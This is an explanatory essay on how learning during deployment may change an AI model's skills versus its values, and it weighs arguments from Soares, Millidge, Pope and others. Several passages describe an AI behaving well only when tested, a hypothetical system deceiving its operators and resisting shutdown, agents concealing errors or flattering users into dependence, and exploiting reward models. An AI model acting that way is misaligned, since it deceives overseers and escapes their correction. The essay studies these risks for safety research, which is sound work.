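# How adaptation during deployment affects an AI system's capabilities and its values

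## What adapts after release, and how a gap between skill and values would show

Test-time adaptation is any change in a released AI model's behavior caused by what it encounters in use. The change can come through the model's context (the text it is currently processing), its memory (notes it keeps between sessions), or its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes). Developers want adaptation because it makes models better at unfamiliar work. Some safety researchers worry that it improves a model's skills while leaving its values uncorrected or eroding them, which would widen the gap between what the model can do and what its developers wanted it to do.

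Most language models get their skills and values before release. In pretraining, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Post-training then teaches it to be a helpful assistant and to refuse harmful requests. After that, the learning normally stops. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the standard sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Outside testers examine a fixed model, and users get that same model until the developer releases a new version.

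### Why a frozen model falls short

The world keeps changing after a model's weights are fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant whose training ended in January. It has no information about a software library released in March, cannot learn a team's conventions, and repeats a mistake that its user has already corrected a hundred times. This mismatch is called distribution shift, which means that the inputs in use differ in kind from the inputs in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the problem is worst in new or specialized fields, where there may be no labelled examples to train on and no reliable way to check answers.

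Better preparation narrows the mismatch without closing it. The company Cursor trains Composer, its coding model, in simulated programming environments that resemble real ones as closely as possible. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is easy to simulate but the person giving the orders is not. For some problems, no preparation could be enough, because a scientific discovery by definition needs ideas that the training data does not contain, as Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. The proposed remedy is to let the model learn from the conditions it actually meets.

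### The routes of adaptation

In-context learning is the lightest form of adaptation. The model adapts using only the examples, instructions and corrections in its prompt, and its weights don't change. The effect lasts only while that material stays in the context. For example, a user might paste in three customer complaints, each labeled under the firm's own filing scheme, and add a fourth without a label. The model then labels the fourth by the same scheme.

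Memory makes such lessons last longer, until someone deletes the stored entry. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Anthropic's model Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up notes in a separate database, and its weights have not changed. Agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can keep richer records. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes one system that distils strategies from its past programming attempts and another that stores its successes and failures and retrieves the relevant ones when a new task arrives. Agents can also store tools they have written, or change the order in which several models work together. Feedback on earlier tasks guides all these changes, and it may come from a user, a test that the work passed or failed, or the model's own critique.

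That last property matters for safety because someone who finds a harmful document in a memory store can remove it. But according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

Test-time training does change weights, though usually only for the length of one answer. The clearest demonstration dates from late 2024, when Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tried it on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows between two and seven pairs of grids, before and after some hidden rule has acted on them, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Their method turns the demonstrations into practice material:

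1. Hold back one demonstration pair and treat it as a question with a known answer, with the other pairs as examples. Do this for each pair in turn.
2. Multiply these practice puzzles by shuffling the examples and by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids.
3. Take a small number of training steps on the practice puzzles, changing only a small add-on set of weights and leaving the main model alone.
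4. Solve the real puzzle with the add-on in place, then train a fresh add-on for the next puzzle.

A model with eight billion weights, which the team had first trained on synthetic puzzles of the same sort, went from 18.3% to 47.1% on the public set. Some of that gain came from a voting scheme that pooled the model's answers to rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle. The team used no such voting on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks, so the comparison with in-context learning is cleaner there. With ten examples in the prompt, the model scored 50.5%; training on the same ten examples before answering raised that to 57.8%. But accuracy on true-or-false logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%, and Akyürek and colleagues suspect that tasks needing step-by-step computation gain little. None of these scores is a record now, and the team's own comparison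 lists OpenAI's o3 model at 82.8% on the grid puzzles. The lasting finding is that a few temporary weight updates can supply a skill that the same examples in the prompt did not.

Those puzzles came with worked examples, which test-time reinforcement learning does not need. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each question 64 times, the most frequent answer becomes a provisional answer key, and training rewards the responses that match it. A seven-billion-weight mathematics model's score rose from 12.9 to 40.2 on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, but fell from 29.1 to 27.7 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The new weights stayed in place after each run, and the gains carried over to benchmarks the model had not practised on, so this change is more lasting than an add-on used for only one puzzle.

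Wang and colleagues work out when a model can learn from its own majority vote. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the chance that a single response is correct. A larger vote makes the right answer key more likely if ρ is above one half, and the wrong one more likely if ρ is below it. The chance that a vote of *m* responses departs from the model's underlying majority is at most exp(−2*m*(ρ − ½)²). So if the model is right four times in ten and the vote has 301 responses, it will train itself towards the wrong answer with a probability above 99.7%. The procedure can't detect the mistake, because a large wrong majority looks just like a large right one. The reward measures agreement, which is a good guide to truth where the model is mostly right, but there's no obvious reason for it to be a guide to whether a request deserves an answer at all.

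When a computer can score the work, developers can use that score instead of a vote. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained an open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, on a single problem for 50 rounds of 512 attempts, at a cost of about $500. Their reward gives exponentially more weight to the best attempts, since the aim is to find one excellent solution. In January 2026 they reported a program for a graphics chip that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. By October, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, had split the job between two models. A small model learns during the run and proposes changes of strategy, and a much larger frozen model turns the proposals into code. On a problem of packing irregular pieces into a board, the pair scored 91.89, compared with 89.10 for the best human solution. This split makes it harder to talk about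 "the model" adapting, because the large model keeps whatever post-training put into it but now gets its instructions from a model whose weights have changed.

Repeated fine-tuning is the most durable route. The developer gathers data from use, updates the main model and releases the result to everyone. Cursor can do this for Composer as often as every five hours. It converts billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests for regressions and releases the new version. In a live comparison, Jackson and colleagues found that 2.28% more of the model's edits survived in users' code and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but each version starts from the last, so both gains and damage can accumulate. Customers may also fine-tune a released model on their own material. This is called benign fine-tuning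 when the material has no harmful content.

Not every weight update produces usable skill. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examined a model that researchers trained on a series of invented facts. Training on a bare statement of a fact taught the model to recite it. Using varied restatements instead reduced the gap between reciting a fact and using it from 27.4 points to 5.4.

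*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes in-context learning and memory as already widely used, and changing weights after deployment as a matter of research. Judging by Composer, weight changes after deployment are starting to move beyond research, at least for coding tools.

### Skill, values and their stand-ins

Capability, or skill, is how well a system can achieve a goal in given conditions, whatever the goal. Values are the goals the system actually pursues and how it trades them off when they conflict. If a bookkeeping agent takes half as long to reconcile a firm's accounts after a month of working there, its skill has grown. Whether it would still report an error that embarrasses the manager who rates its work depends on its values. Alignment is how closely those values match the ones its developers intended. The capability-alignment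 gap is the difference between how well the system can pursue goals in new conditions and how closely its values match the intended ones.

Skill is fairly easy to measure, because researchers can check the answer to a puzzle or time a program. No comparable measure exists for values, so researchers use proxies. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that it fulfils, so a lower rate is safer. A low refusal rate doesn't always mean a high attack success rate, because a model that tries to write a virus but produces broken code has neither refused nor succeeded. Other studies ask the model what it believes, or use persona measures, which track how far it has moved from its trained assistant character.

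All of these can change while the model's goals stay the same. A model that stops refusing may have become more obedient to all requests, good and bad, without acquiring new aims. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) offer this explanation in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* for models that became less safe after practising on harmless instructions. They also describe a distortion that increases refusals. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, so a majority vote counts them as agreeing and rewards them strongly, whereas harmful answers differ in their wording and split the vote. Such a rise in refusals is no better evidence of the model's aims than the fall was.

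Another weakness of stated beliefs is that a model may give the answers its training rewarded but act differently when given a task. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that a sufficiently capable model has both the incentive and the ability to look aligned, so it can look aligned without being aligned. A system that adapts during deployment might learn to recognize the style of a safety test and be careful only during such tests.

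Stand-ins for values, such as refusal rates, still matter because a model that has begun to help with malware is dangerous whatever its aims are, and its operator should want to know. But a claim that adaptation has changed a model's *values* needs stronger evidence, such as the model pursuing the same unintended end across several kinds of situation, including ones where doing so worsens its performance on the task. Few experiments test for this. In most cases, a shift in refusals is evidence that a safeguard has weakened, but it doesn't show what aims, if any, the model now has.

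### Four patterns

The worry about adaptation concerns both skill and values, so a test has to measure both in the same model, before and after the same adaptation. A gain in skill from one experiment cannot be combined with a loss of safety from another, because the two may have used different data or different amounts of training. The headline results of Akyürek, Zuo and Yuksekgonul and their colleagues are all task scores, which show that skill can rise but not whether values changed.

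Here are four possible outcomes, with invented numbers. Skill is the percentage of unfamiliar tasks the model completes. The values score is the percentage of test situations with conflicting goals in which the model pursues the goal its developers intended. Before adaptation, the model scores 40 on skill and 90 on values.

| Pattern | Skill afterwards | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shared improvement | 60 | 95 |
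| Skill alone | 60 | 90 |
| Erosion | 60 | 75 |
| General damage | 25 | 75 |

Only the erosion row shows adaptation trading values for skill. In the general damage row, values fall just as far, but skill falls too. An operator would be right to withdraw the model in that case, though the result is evidence of bad training and doesn't support the idea that learning favours skill over values. Readers of a study that reported only the values column could not distinguish the two rows.

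A model's starting score also limits what a test can find. A model that starts at 99 on a values test has almost no room to improve, so if its skill rises, its values will nearly always appear either unchanged or worse. A fair test needs value questions hard enough that the model gets many of them wrong before it adapts.

People most often misread the pattern in which skill alone changes. Subtracting one column from the other to show that the gap has grown by 20 points means little, because completed tasks and intended goals have no common unit. The gap widens in a way that matters if a fixed flaw does more damage as skill grows. In the table, the model pursues the wrong goal in 10 situations out of 100. If it is as good at achieving wrong goals as right ones, it achieves 4 of those 10 before adaptation and 6 afterwards, so harm rises by half even though its values have not changed. But if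 the flaw is a habit of flattering the user, greater skill at bookkeeping may not increase the damage.

Anthropic has described a real case in which greater ability increased the potential for damage. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model apparently the best-aligned it had released up to then, but also judged that it carried the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It added that the model's skill in software and cybersecurity made it more capable of working around restrictions. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes Anthropic's analogy for reconciling these judgements, in which a careful, seasoned mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, essentially because the guide's skill takes them onto harder climbs. Because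 Anthropic was comparing models it had trained separately, the case supports the point that skill can increase potential damage but leaves open whether learning during use keeps values fixed while skill grows.

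## The view that the world corrects skills but not values

According to a well-known argument, learning during use leaves an AI system's values where training put them, because the world doesn't correct bad goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at wrong goals. For example, someone who believes that a bridge can hold ten tonnes when it can hold only five learns otherwise when it collapses under a heavy lorry. But the collapse would not show a saboteur that he was wrong to want it.

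Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the institute, gave a fuller version of the argument the same year. Both men were writing about future systems far more capable than the models of the time, and Soares expected a fairly sudden jump in ability that he called the "sharp left turn". They were discussing AI development in general, not stored memories or test-time training. The argument still applies to these because it depends on the kind of feedback a learner gets. A released model that keeps learning gets plenty of that feedback, such as program crashes and customer complaints.

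### The argument, premise by premise

Soares argues that good capabilities form something like an attractor, a state that many different starting points lead to. In his view, very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares these lessons to the laws of arithmetic, which underlie many separate facts about pooling and sharing apples. But this attractor has a "free parameter", because it leaves open what the system is trying to achieve. He sees no similarly strong attractor drawing the system's goals towards what the developers wanted.

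Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Accurate beliefs and good plans help with nearly any goal, so nearly any task gives a learner reason to improve them.
2. The world tests beliefs and plans whether or not anyone has arranged a test.
3. A system can become very good at reaching goals whatever those goals are.
4. Only people, and signals that people build, push a system's goals towards the ones people intended.
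5. A system that examines its own goals will judge them by the goals it already has.

If all five hold, a system that meets new conditions after release will tend to correct the flaws in its skills but not those in its values.

Later defenders of the view support the first premise by pointing out how little developers know about their own training. Data contains wrong labels, software contains bugs, and models find strategies that nobody thought of, yet models still tend to gain skills. If a team means to train a model on weather records but loads Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model will forecast poorly, but it will know more than it did before. Even a model that cheats an automatic grader has to be ingenious to do so, provided the grader is good.

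The same carelessness does more harm to values. Suppose developers want a model to have something like human sympathy, but train it on ten million calculus exercises. A sympathetic model might spend part of its effort considering whether the exercises were worth doing or what its supervisors thought of it. A model with a stranger goal that let it concentrate would score higher, so training would select for that goal. Human ratings can cause a similar problem if raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity.

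Defenders also argue that neural networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their data. The world is full of regularities, so the simplest rule that predicts it well will contain a decent description of it. The simplest rule for pleasing human raters must also contain a decent description of the raters, but it doesn't have to include any desire for the things they were trying to encourage.

All this explains why a model might have flawed values at release. Whether it keeps them depends on what it learns afterwards.

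### A wrong logarithm and a wish to be needed

Defenders of this view use two invented cases to show why a capable model would fix a false belief but keep a bad goal. In the first, a quirk of the training problems has taught a model that the answer to a logarithm question nearly always begins with 2. The model can otherwise calculate logarithms, since it has to get the remaining digits right.

Suppose a model needs the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, which is about 3.699, but out of habit writes 2.699. Converting that back gives 500, which is ten times too small. If the number goes into a simulation of a suspension bridge in a storm, the results won't fit with anything else the model knows about the bridge. The model then traces the error to the logarithm and tries again without the habit, so no person has to notice the habit or design a lesson against it.

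In the other case, developers trained the model to be kind, but their raters sometimes gave flattery higher marks. The model came to value seeming kind and, when it can, making people psychologically dependent on it. Later it notices this desire in its own behavior. Depending on its other values, it might drop the flattery, drop the kindness, or merge the two into a new trait that leads to different behavior. None of these choices produces an obvious error, such as a program crash, that would correct the model.

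I think the difference arises because a model finds errors by checking its work against its goals. The wrong logarithm counts as a mistake because the model's goal is a working simulation. To find a fault in a goal, the model can only check it against its other goals.

The dependence case is a good example, because a user who has come to rely on a model may well give it higher ratings. But there are still signs that something has gone wrong, such as users who stop seeing their friends or can't do their jobs when the service is down. A capable model could detect these signs and have no reason to treat them as bad. An operator who disapproves can supply a reason by marking such conversations down. Defenders of the view accept this, but claim that someone has to do it deliberately and accurately, which nobody had to do for the logarithm.

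### Adrenaline and contraception

Human evolution is the one real precedent for this view. Natural selection shaped people's bodies and desires in conditions that have mostly disappeared, and some of the results no longer fit. A surge of adrenaline helps someone who has just seen a tiger, but it is a nuisance in a maths exam, so students who want to pass try to stay calm. Sexual desire used to lead fairly reliably to reproduction, until people invented contraception and weakened that link. Most people don't regard this as a fault to correct.

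Soares argues from the same history. Inclusive genetic fitness is, roughly, how successfully an animal passes on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Selection favored apes that ate and mated in ways that raised their fitness, although no ape could have reasoned about fitness. Humans can reason about it, and could now eat only to help themselves reproduce, and only as much as that requires, but hardly anyone wants to live like that. Soares observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their pleasures with a calculation of fitness.

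The comparison with evolution arguably fits test-time adaptation better than it fits training. If evolution corresponds to training before release, what a person learns in a lifetime corresponds to learning in use, and people seem to correct the adrenaline but not the desire. But this is a single case, and natural selection could not look ahead, or examine a brain and start again when a desire came out wrong. Soares grants that developers, who can foresee the difficulty and adjust their training, have a better chance than natural selection had. Some critics go further and argue that evolution is too unlike AI training to be much of a guide to it.

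The example also supports a weaker conclusion than people sometimes draw from it. When people learned to make condoms and refine sugar, they gained new ways to satisfy the same appetites for sex and rich food. So human history looks like a case in which skills improved and values stayed the same, but the results for fitness changed.

### Uncorrected values and eroded values

Even if every premise holds, the argument implies only that flawed values will stay flawed, not that they will get worse. People easily confuse the two because even an unchanged flaw can do more damage as skill grows.

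Operators should care whether a model's values stay the same or erode during deployment, because erosion would put a pre-release examination out of date. If the values stay the same, a good examination remains informative for as long as the model is in use, provided the examiners allow for its growing skill.

The argument needs another premise to show that uncorrected values erode. One candidate is that updates disturb values by accident and nothing restores them. In a toy calculation, each update moves a model's score on some measure of values by about one point in a random direction. If nothing pulls the score back, its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of updates. It reaches about 20 points after 400 updates, which take twelve weeks at Cursor's fastest pace of release. If some check removes a tenth of the accumulated distance before each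 update, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3 points, however long the process runs.

If a model starts out well aligned, random changes to its values will mostly make them worse, because they have more room to worsen than to improve. The same kind of change might just as easily help a model that starts with poor values.

Whether disturbances add up depends on the method. Akyürek and colleagues trained temporary weights for each puzzle and discarded them after the answer, so any harm to values would have been discarded too. Lasting updates to a main model are more worrying, and the developer has to provide a safeguard, for example by retesting each version and repairing whatever has got worse. People seem to have a safeguard of this sort built in. Compassion generally survives a lifetime of learning, perhaps because an inborn response keeps rewarding it whenever someone believes that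 a friend is happy or suffering, even a friend far away. A language model may have no equivalent unless its developers build one.

Accidental disturbance also threatens skills. A model that trains for months on bookkeeping may get worse at chemistry, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and more bookkeeping won't restore the lost skill. In this respect, a skill the model isn't using is no safer than its values. Defenders of the view can still reply that once the model has chemistry to do again, its failures will give it something to learn from, whereas a weakened scruple may come up every day without causing a failure that anyone notices.

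The other candidate is that the feedback favors behavior that the values forbid. For example, the bookkeeping agent's manager would rather not hear about an embarrassing error. If the manager rates the agent's work and the agent learns from the ratings, it gets slightly higher ratings each time it keeps quiet about an error. This pressure is always in the same direction, so its effects add up faster than those of random changes. A steady push of a twentieth of a point per update moves the score 20 points in 400 updates, which is about as far as random steps of a full point would typically move it.

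Soares makes the strong claim that growing capability will break existing alignment. He argues that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, so training it to accept shutdown works against its other goals. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that uses video games to train its systems to pursue objectives written in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral dilemmas correctly. The training appears to work until one system becomes far more capable. That system still avoids persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely, as it was trained to, because accurate beliefs are useful to it. But its training to accept shutdown fails, and it begins to deceive its operators when deception helps.

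This thought experiment illustrates what the claim means but gives no evidence for it. It also differs from the bookkeeping case, because the system's deepest goal need not have changed. The trained habits that had kept that goal in check broke down. A test that counted refusals or cooperation with shutdown would still show erosion.

Feedback can also favor what the values require. A coding agent that admits its fix didn't work may save its user an afternoon, and a user who realizes this will reward the honesty. So whether feedback favors the values depends on who is judging and how much they can see. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was fairly optimistic about how much people can see in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He judged that they could still understand what the models of the day were doing by reading their work directly, with help from other models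 with long transcripts. But he also discussed reinforcement learning on long tasks as a possible source of misalignment. An operator who can follow the accounts can stop rewarding the hidden error, but ratings from a busy manager offer much less protection.

Soares says in advance that he won't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against him. He might change his mind if researchers gained a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if systems passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He admits that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late, and says he doesn't find this convenient. Experiments on current models can therefore do little to confirm or refute his full prediction.

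The narrower claim about adaptation is easier to test. Researchers could plant two flaws in a model, the logarithm habit and the desire to make users dependent, and let it learn from several months of ordinary work. If the view is right, the habit should fade and the desire should stay about as strong. If the desire grew stronger or spread to new situations, that would count as erosion. If it faded without anyone penalizing it, that would be strong evidence against the view.

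### When the world doesn't correct skills either

The model in the logarithm example finds its mistake because the failure is quick and easy to trace. With many other skills, failures are slow to appear or hard to trace. It may take thirty years to find out whether a model's pension advice was good. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, partly because many patients recovered anyway.

Test-time reinforcement learning can fail in the same way, since a model that trains on its own majority vote will reinforce its mistakes on questions it usually gets wrong. The premise that the world tests beliefs even when nobody arranges a test does not hold here, because the model never compares its answers with the world.

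Defenders of the view concede that a model can fix a flaw in its skills only if it can see that something isn't working and can still think clearly enough to find the flaw. That seems right, but it weakens the contrast between skills and values, because some skills get steady correction and others get almost none.

The best reply for defenders of this view is that a model uses the same general habits of reasoning in every field. A model that relies too heavily on small samples might never get feedback on its pension advice, but the same habit will cause problems when it tests software, and a correction learned there could carry over. I find this convincing for broad reasoning skills, but less so for knowledge that matters in only one field, such as how a particular pension rule will work out in practice.

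On this view, the gap between skills and values should grow more in some kinds of work than in others. Adaptation should improve skill quickly when a computer can measure the result, as when it times a program or checks a proof, and a system with flawed values will then act on them more capably. The gap is less likely to grow in work where nobody can tell good results from bad, because skill may not improve much there.

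Misleading feedback can be worse than none. If a client can't follow the accounts, a bookkeeping agent that learns from the client's ratings will learn to do whatever pleases the client. Its bookkeeping might get worse while it gets better at sounding reassuring. Defenders of the view could fairly say that even this faulty training teaches a kind of skill, though not the one the operator wanted. Whether a study finds a loss or a gain in skill would depend on whether it measures the accuracy of the accounts or the agent's persuasiveness.

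### A system that wants to know what its developers meant

Even if a system can judge its goals only by its other goals, the world can correct its values if what it wants most is to do what its developers meant. What they meant is a fact about the world, so the model can be wrong about it, much as it was wrong about the logarithm. It can read what they wrote, ask them about doubtful cases and notice when they object. If it found that it wanted to make users dependent, it would have a reason to get rid of that desire. Getting better at understanding people would therefore also improve the model's values.

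Defenders of the view agree that this could happen but deny that it happens by default. They reply that someone first has to instill that desire in the model, cleanly enough that it outweighs the model's other desires, using the same tools that produced the contaminated kindness. During training, a model that wants its developers' approval may behave almost exactly like one that wants to do what they meant. The two would behave differently when the developers were mistaken or weren't looking.

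Soares also argues that understanding what the developers meant would not be enough to give a system their values. He is not reassured that language models handle moral dilemmas as well as they handle other questions. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, he notes, but that is no reason to think that a much cleverer chimpanzee would be more willing than a much cleverer squirrel to give up its hunger once it understood genetic fitness. He expects models' scores on measures of alignment to keep improving before the sharp left turn and to create a false sense of security. If he is right, a model that learns during deployment what its operator wants has gained a skill, and a test of its values has to examine what it does with that knowledge.

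A model also has some reason not to want its values corrected. Whatever its current goals are, it is less likely to achieve them if it lets developers change them. For example, a model that likes being needed has a reason not to ask whether it should like being needed.

I think the reply is right about what happens by default, but developers don't have to accept the default. The strength of the reply depends on how accurately they must instill the desire. If the desire has to be nearly perfect, any flaw left over from training will persist. But a rough version might be enough if it led the model to ask about doubtful cases and to accept answers that put it at a disadvantage, such as by making it less liked. Each answer could then correct the model's idea of what its developers wanted, giving its values a source of correction much like the one its skills have. Neither Soares nor the later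 defenders work out how imperfect the desire can be before this fails.

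## The views that values adapt too, or that adaptation follows its data

A rough wish to do what people want might be enough if what people want is easy to learn, and the AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks it is. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so a system's grasp of human values should hold up in new conditions at least as well as its skills do. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, had reached a similarly hopeful conclusion a year earlier from a different argument. If they are right, a model that keeps learning after release could improve both its skills and its grasp of human values.

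Other researchers think adaptation strengthens whatever tendencies are already present in the data and the model, and they doubt that it favors either skill or values. On this view, a developer who wants to predict how a model will change should look at the data it is learning from.

### Judging is easier than doing

Millidge started from a passing remark in a paper about training on human feedback. In that kind of training, a reward model learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and the main model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The paper conjectured that the judge usually generalizes better than the writer. Millidge gives five reasons to believe it:

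1. Reward models are cheap to train. Often a single layer on top of the main model is enough, which suggests that the main model already represents what people care about.
2. A judge can treat anything unfamiliar as bad and will mostly do fine. A system that has to get something done can't be so cautious, because it needs to explore.
3. Checking an answer is generally easier than finding one. It takes one multiplication to confirm that 89 × 97 is 8,633, but someone looking for those factors might try two dozen primes first.
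4. People are much better at criticizing results than at producing them, and they seldom mistake a bad situation for a good one.
5. Young children know what they want, even in situations new to them, long before they can bring it about.

He adds that people write about their values constantly, so a language model learns them almost for free in pretraining.

Some of these reasons are weaker than others. People don't agree on what counts as a good outcome the way mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. An agent so cautious that it treats every unfamiliar request as bad is no use for the unfamiliar work that adaptation is supposed to help with. And Millidge himself says that one of the two main causes of human problems is not knowing what one wants, which is in tension with the claim that values are the easy part.

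The larger difficulty is that a system that judges well may not act well. Soares had already argued that understanding people's values is different from sharing them, and Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in the parts of a system that act without planning. He also concedes that a main model trained hard against a weaker reward model can find answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. This matters for learning during deployment because, if a developer freezes the reward model and trains the main model against it for months, the main model may get steadily better at exploiting the same mistakes. Millidge's argument is more convincing when the judge keeps learning too, or when it is a person who can reconsider.

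### What evolution did differently

The opposing view draws on human history, in which people's abilities grew rapidly while their appetites stayed much the same. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that this rapid growth had a cause that AI development lacks. At two updates a second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years. Natural selection then makes one slight adjustment to the species' genes, and what each brain has learned is lost at death. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of that learning through culture, knowledge advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers already use most of their computing power to train one large model, so they have no comparable loss of learning to fix.

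Pope says a developer could repeat evolution's failure only by building a learner whose training objective leaves out human values, giving it about a billion times as much optimization as the process overseeing it, and then never intervening.

He also rejects the usual description of modern appetites as old values that failed in a new environment, because a person born today is a new learner whose brain trains from birth on modern experiences. This is a good answer to people who use evolution to predict how a frozen model will behave. It is less reassuring about a model that keeps learning during deployment, because the values it develops may depend on what its new environment rewards.

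Pope expects that changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, would make almost no difference to how nice a language model is, whereas changing the data could make a lot. He argues that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. Developers already train models on hugely varied internet text, and he reasons that if some ordinary part of that text could break alignment methods, those methods wouldn't work as well as they do.

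But safety training normally comes after training on internet text, so it can correct what the model learned from that text. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) calls this the last-mover advantage of safety work. Learning after release removes this advantage because it comes after safety training.

Pope also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven technical advances, such as faster ways to train, and expects no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairings. He recommends testing this by picking a pair and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective. But those advances are changes in how people build models, and he worries more about models that repeatedly refine their own training data. He writes that this could create strange feedback loops that lead a model away from human-compatible values, though he still thinks the risk is manageable.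 A model that trains on its own majority vote, or an agent that writes its own memories, is closer to this case than to a change of optimizer, so Pope is least optimistic about some of the methods that matter most for adaptation during deployment.

### What a correcting user adds

Neither Millidge nor Pope discusses users who correct a released model, but their arguments extend naturally to this case. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post written at the AI company Goodfire, argues that values lack the kind of external check that a failed calculation provides for skills. A user who objects to what a model did provides such a check.

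Suppose a bookkeeping agent subtracts a supplier's refund from the same supplier's bill and records only the difference. The client tells it that she wants to see both amounts. The developers would have had to imagine this case to train for it before release, but after release the client is there when the question comes up. She knows the answer and can give it even if she can't do the accounts herself.

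Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who is mostly pessimistic about alignment, offers a more dramatic example in support of the optimists in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. People can therefore teach a model preferences about things nobody can do yet. If the model is unsure, it can ask, or do nothing until someone answers.

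Greater skill should also help with this. A capable agent might infer from the refund that the client dislikes hidden adjustments in general, while a weaker one would learn only how to record refunds. If so, a single complaint would correct more of the capable agent's behavior.

The correction improves the agent's values only if the client notices the problem and wants what the developers intended. A client who enjoys flattery will correct the agent in the wrong direction. The agent also has to learn the right lesson, when it could instead learn to hide its adjustments better. These conditions make the optimistic view testable. If it is right, the model's desire to make people dependent on it should fade where users can see what is happening and complain, even if no developer tries to remove it. Optimists have much less reason to expect improvement where users can't see it.

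### Adaptation without a direction of its own

Pope's principle that training makes similar actions more likely applies to bad behavior as much as to good. Taken alone, it supports the view that adaptation follows its data. Khattar and colleagues state this view most directly, for test-time reinforcement learning. They found that the method strengthened refusals when a model mostly refused and harmful answers when it mostly complied.

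A toy calculation shows how one training rule can have opposite effects depending on where a model starts. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of the model's majority response by 1.5. After five rounds, a model that initially refused 70% of some type of harmful request will refuse about 95%, while one that initially refused 30% will refuse about 5%. The same arithmetic applies to right and wrong answers in mathematics, so the rule works the same way on skills and values.

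When the reward comes from a job instead of a vote, the job determines how the system changes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats deployment as a new phase of post-training in which the objective is to do the assigned work well. It compares this to how jobs change people. Staff whose pay depends on billable hours can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating customers. It also cites an experiment that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. An agent could become very good at that job without its values improving.

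Developers can choose the data for ordinary post-training and remove tasks that teach bad lessons. Millidge, in *Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data* (2024), expected them to gain more control as they trained on synthetic data, whose quality they know because they made it. Data from deployment hasn't been selected this way. To compensate, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests adding a small amount of character training each day, which teaches the model its intended personality and principles, before each updated version is redeployed.

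The claim that the world corrects only skills is partly a claim about data. Ordinary work provides plenty of information about what succeeds, but much less about what people would approve of on reflection. Someone who thinks adaptation follows its data can agree with this and still disagree with Soares about how hard it is to supply the missing information. Soares expects even well-chosen training to fail once a system becomes capable enough, whereas someone who thinks adaptation follows its data has no reason from that view to expect a sudden failure.

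This view risks being true by definition. If a model turns hostile after learning from harmless text, someone can always say that the hostility must have been in the data. That explanation isn't absurd, because researchers have found that training on a narrow fault can produce broad misbehavior, which they call emergent misalignment, and that models can pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them. But the view is predictive only if its defenders can tell beforehand, from the data and the model, which way the behavior will change.

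Models might also change their values by thinking about them. An agent that has learned to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these values conflict, and it might respond by ranking one above the others. If it stores that ranking, the ranking will affect its later work. The data that raised the conflict may not have determined which value the agent ranked first.

### Byrnes on autonomy and supervision

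Byrnes thinks the two sides are partly imagining different kinds of learning. He says progress has three ingredients: generating variations, selecting the ones that work, and accumulating them so that later variations build on earlier successes. Natural selection and science have all three. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics without being given any new data.

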